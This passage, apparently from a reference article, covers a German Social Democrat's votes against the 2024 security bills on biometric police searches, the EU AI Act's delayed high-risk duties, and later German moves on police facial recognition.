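The Bundestag passed both bills on 18 October. The internal security and asylum bill passed by 357 votes to 289, with 8 abstentions, and the counter-terrorism bill by 367 to 280, with 4 abstentions. Kassautzki voted against both, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht 195. Sitzung* (2024). Fifteen Social Democrats opposed the first bill, and seven of them, including Kassautzki and Erik von Malottki from the neighbouring constituency, also opposed the second. Another seven supported the second bill, and Annika Klose is not recorded as voting on it. The other four Social Democrats who had won seats in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern voted for both bills.

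Of the ten Social Democrats who had been full members of the Digital Committee in May, eight, including Marvi and Zorn, voted for both bills, and Carolin Wagner abstained on the first. The coalition members of the committee who criticised the counter-terrorism bill were Kassautzki, Sabine Grützmacher of the Greens and Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP.

The roll call does not show why Kassautzki voted as she did, and she is not among the dozens of members who filed written explanations. The bills also cut benefits for some asylum seekers and extended police powers to search people for knives, either of which could have decided her vote. The second vote reveals more, because members who objected only to the asylum measures could support the counter-terrorism bill. A Green colleague, Müller-Gemmeke, voted for that bill against her own conviction, and her *Persönliche Erklärung* (2024) lists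 the biometric searches among the powers she found highly problematic for civil rights. Kassautzki plausibly had the same objection and acted on it, given her questions about searches without suspicion at the chat control hearing, but she did not say so on the record that day.

Her side lost in the Bundestag, but the police powers did not take effect. The Bundesrat refused to consent to the counter-terrorism bill later the same day, and the coalition collapsed less than three weeks after that.

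### After the coalition

Member states had to name their AI authorities by 2 August 2025. Germany missed the deadline, and the new Bundestag first debated an implementing law on 20 March 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht 66. Sitzung* (2026). The government proposed the Federal Network Agency as the central authority. Two years earlier, Kilian had recommended that agency and Ehrig had leaned towards it. In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, the digital minister, Wildberger (2026), argued the startups' case, citing a founder from Munich whose first customer was American because the legal framework in the United States was faster.

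By then the EU was preparing to delay part of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on live biometric identification, with its exceptions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
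| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, including later biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay matters for facial recognition because German authorities have begun using it before the Act's safeguards take effect. In summer 2025 police in Hesse began regular live identification around Frankfurt's main station, the first such use in Germany, according to a critical paper before the Bundestag. They relied on state law, the route Roth-Isigkeit had described.

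At federal level, interior minister Alexander Dobrindt, whose Christian Social Union governs in coalition with the SPD, has revived the powers that failed in 2024 and added to them. His 2026 bills would let police search the internet for matches to biometric data from criminal cases, and use AI to identify suspects afterwards in video from crime hotspots, according to junge Welt, a left-wing daily that opposes them. They would also let the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police search large collections of data automatically for patterns and hidden connections. If such powers take effect before December 2027, police could use later identification before the Act's high-risk duties apply to it. A rival motion in the Bundestag calls for a law banning the state and private companies from using automated facial recognition to identify people in public, which is close to what AlgorithmWatch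 requested in 2024.
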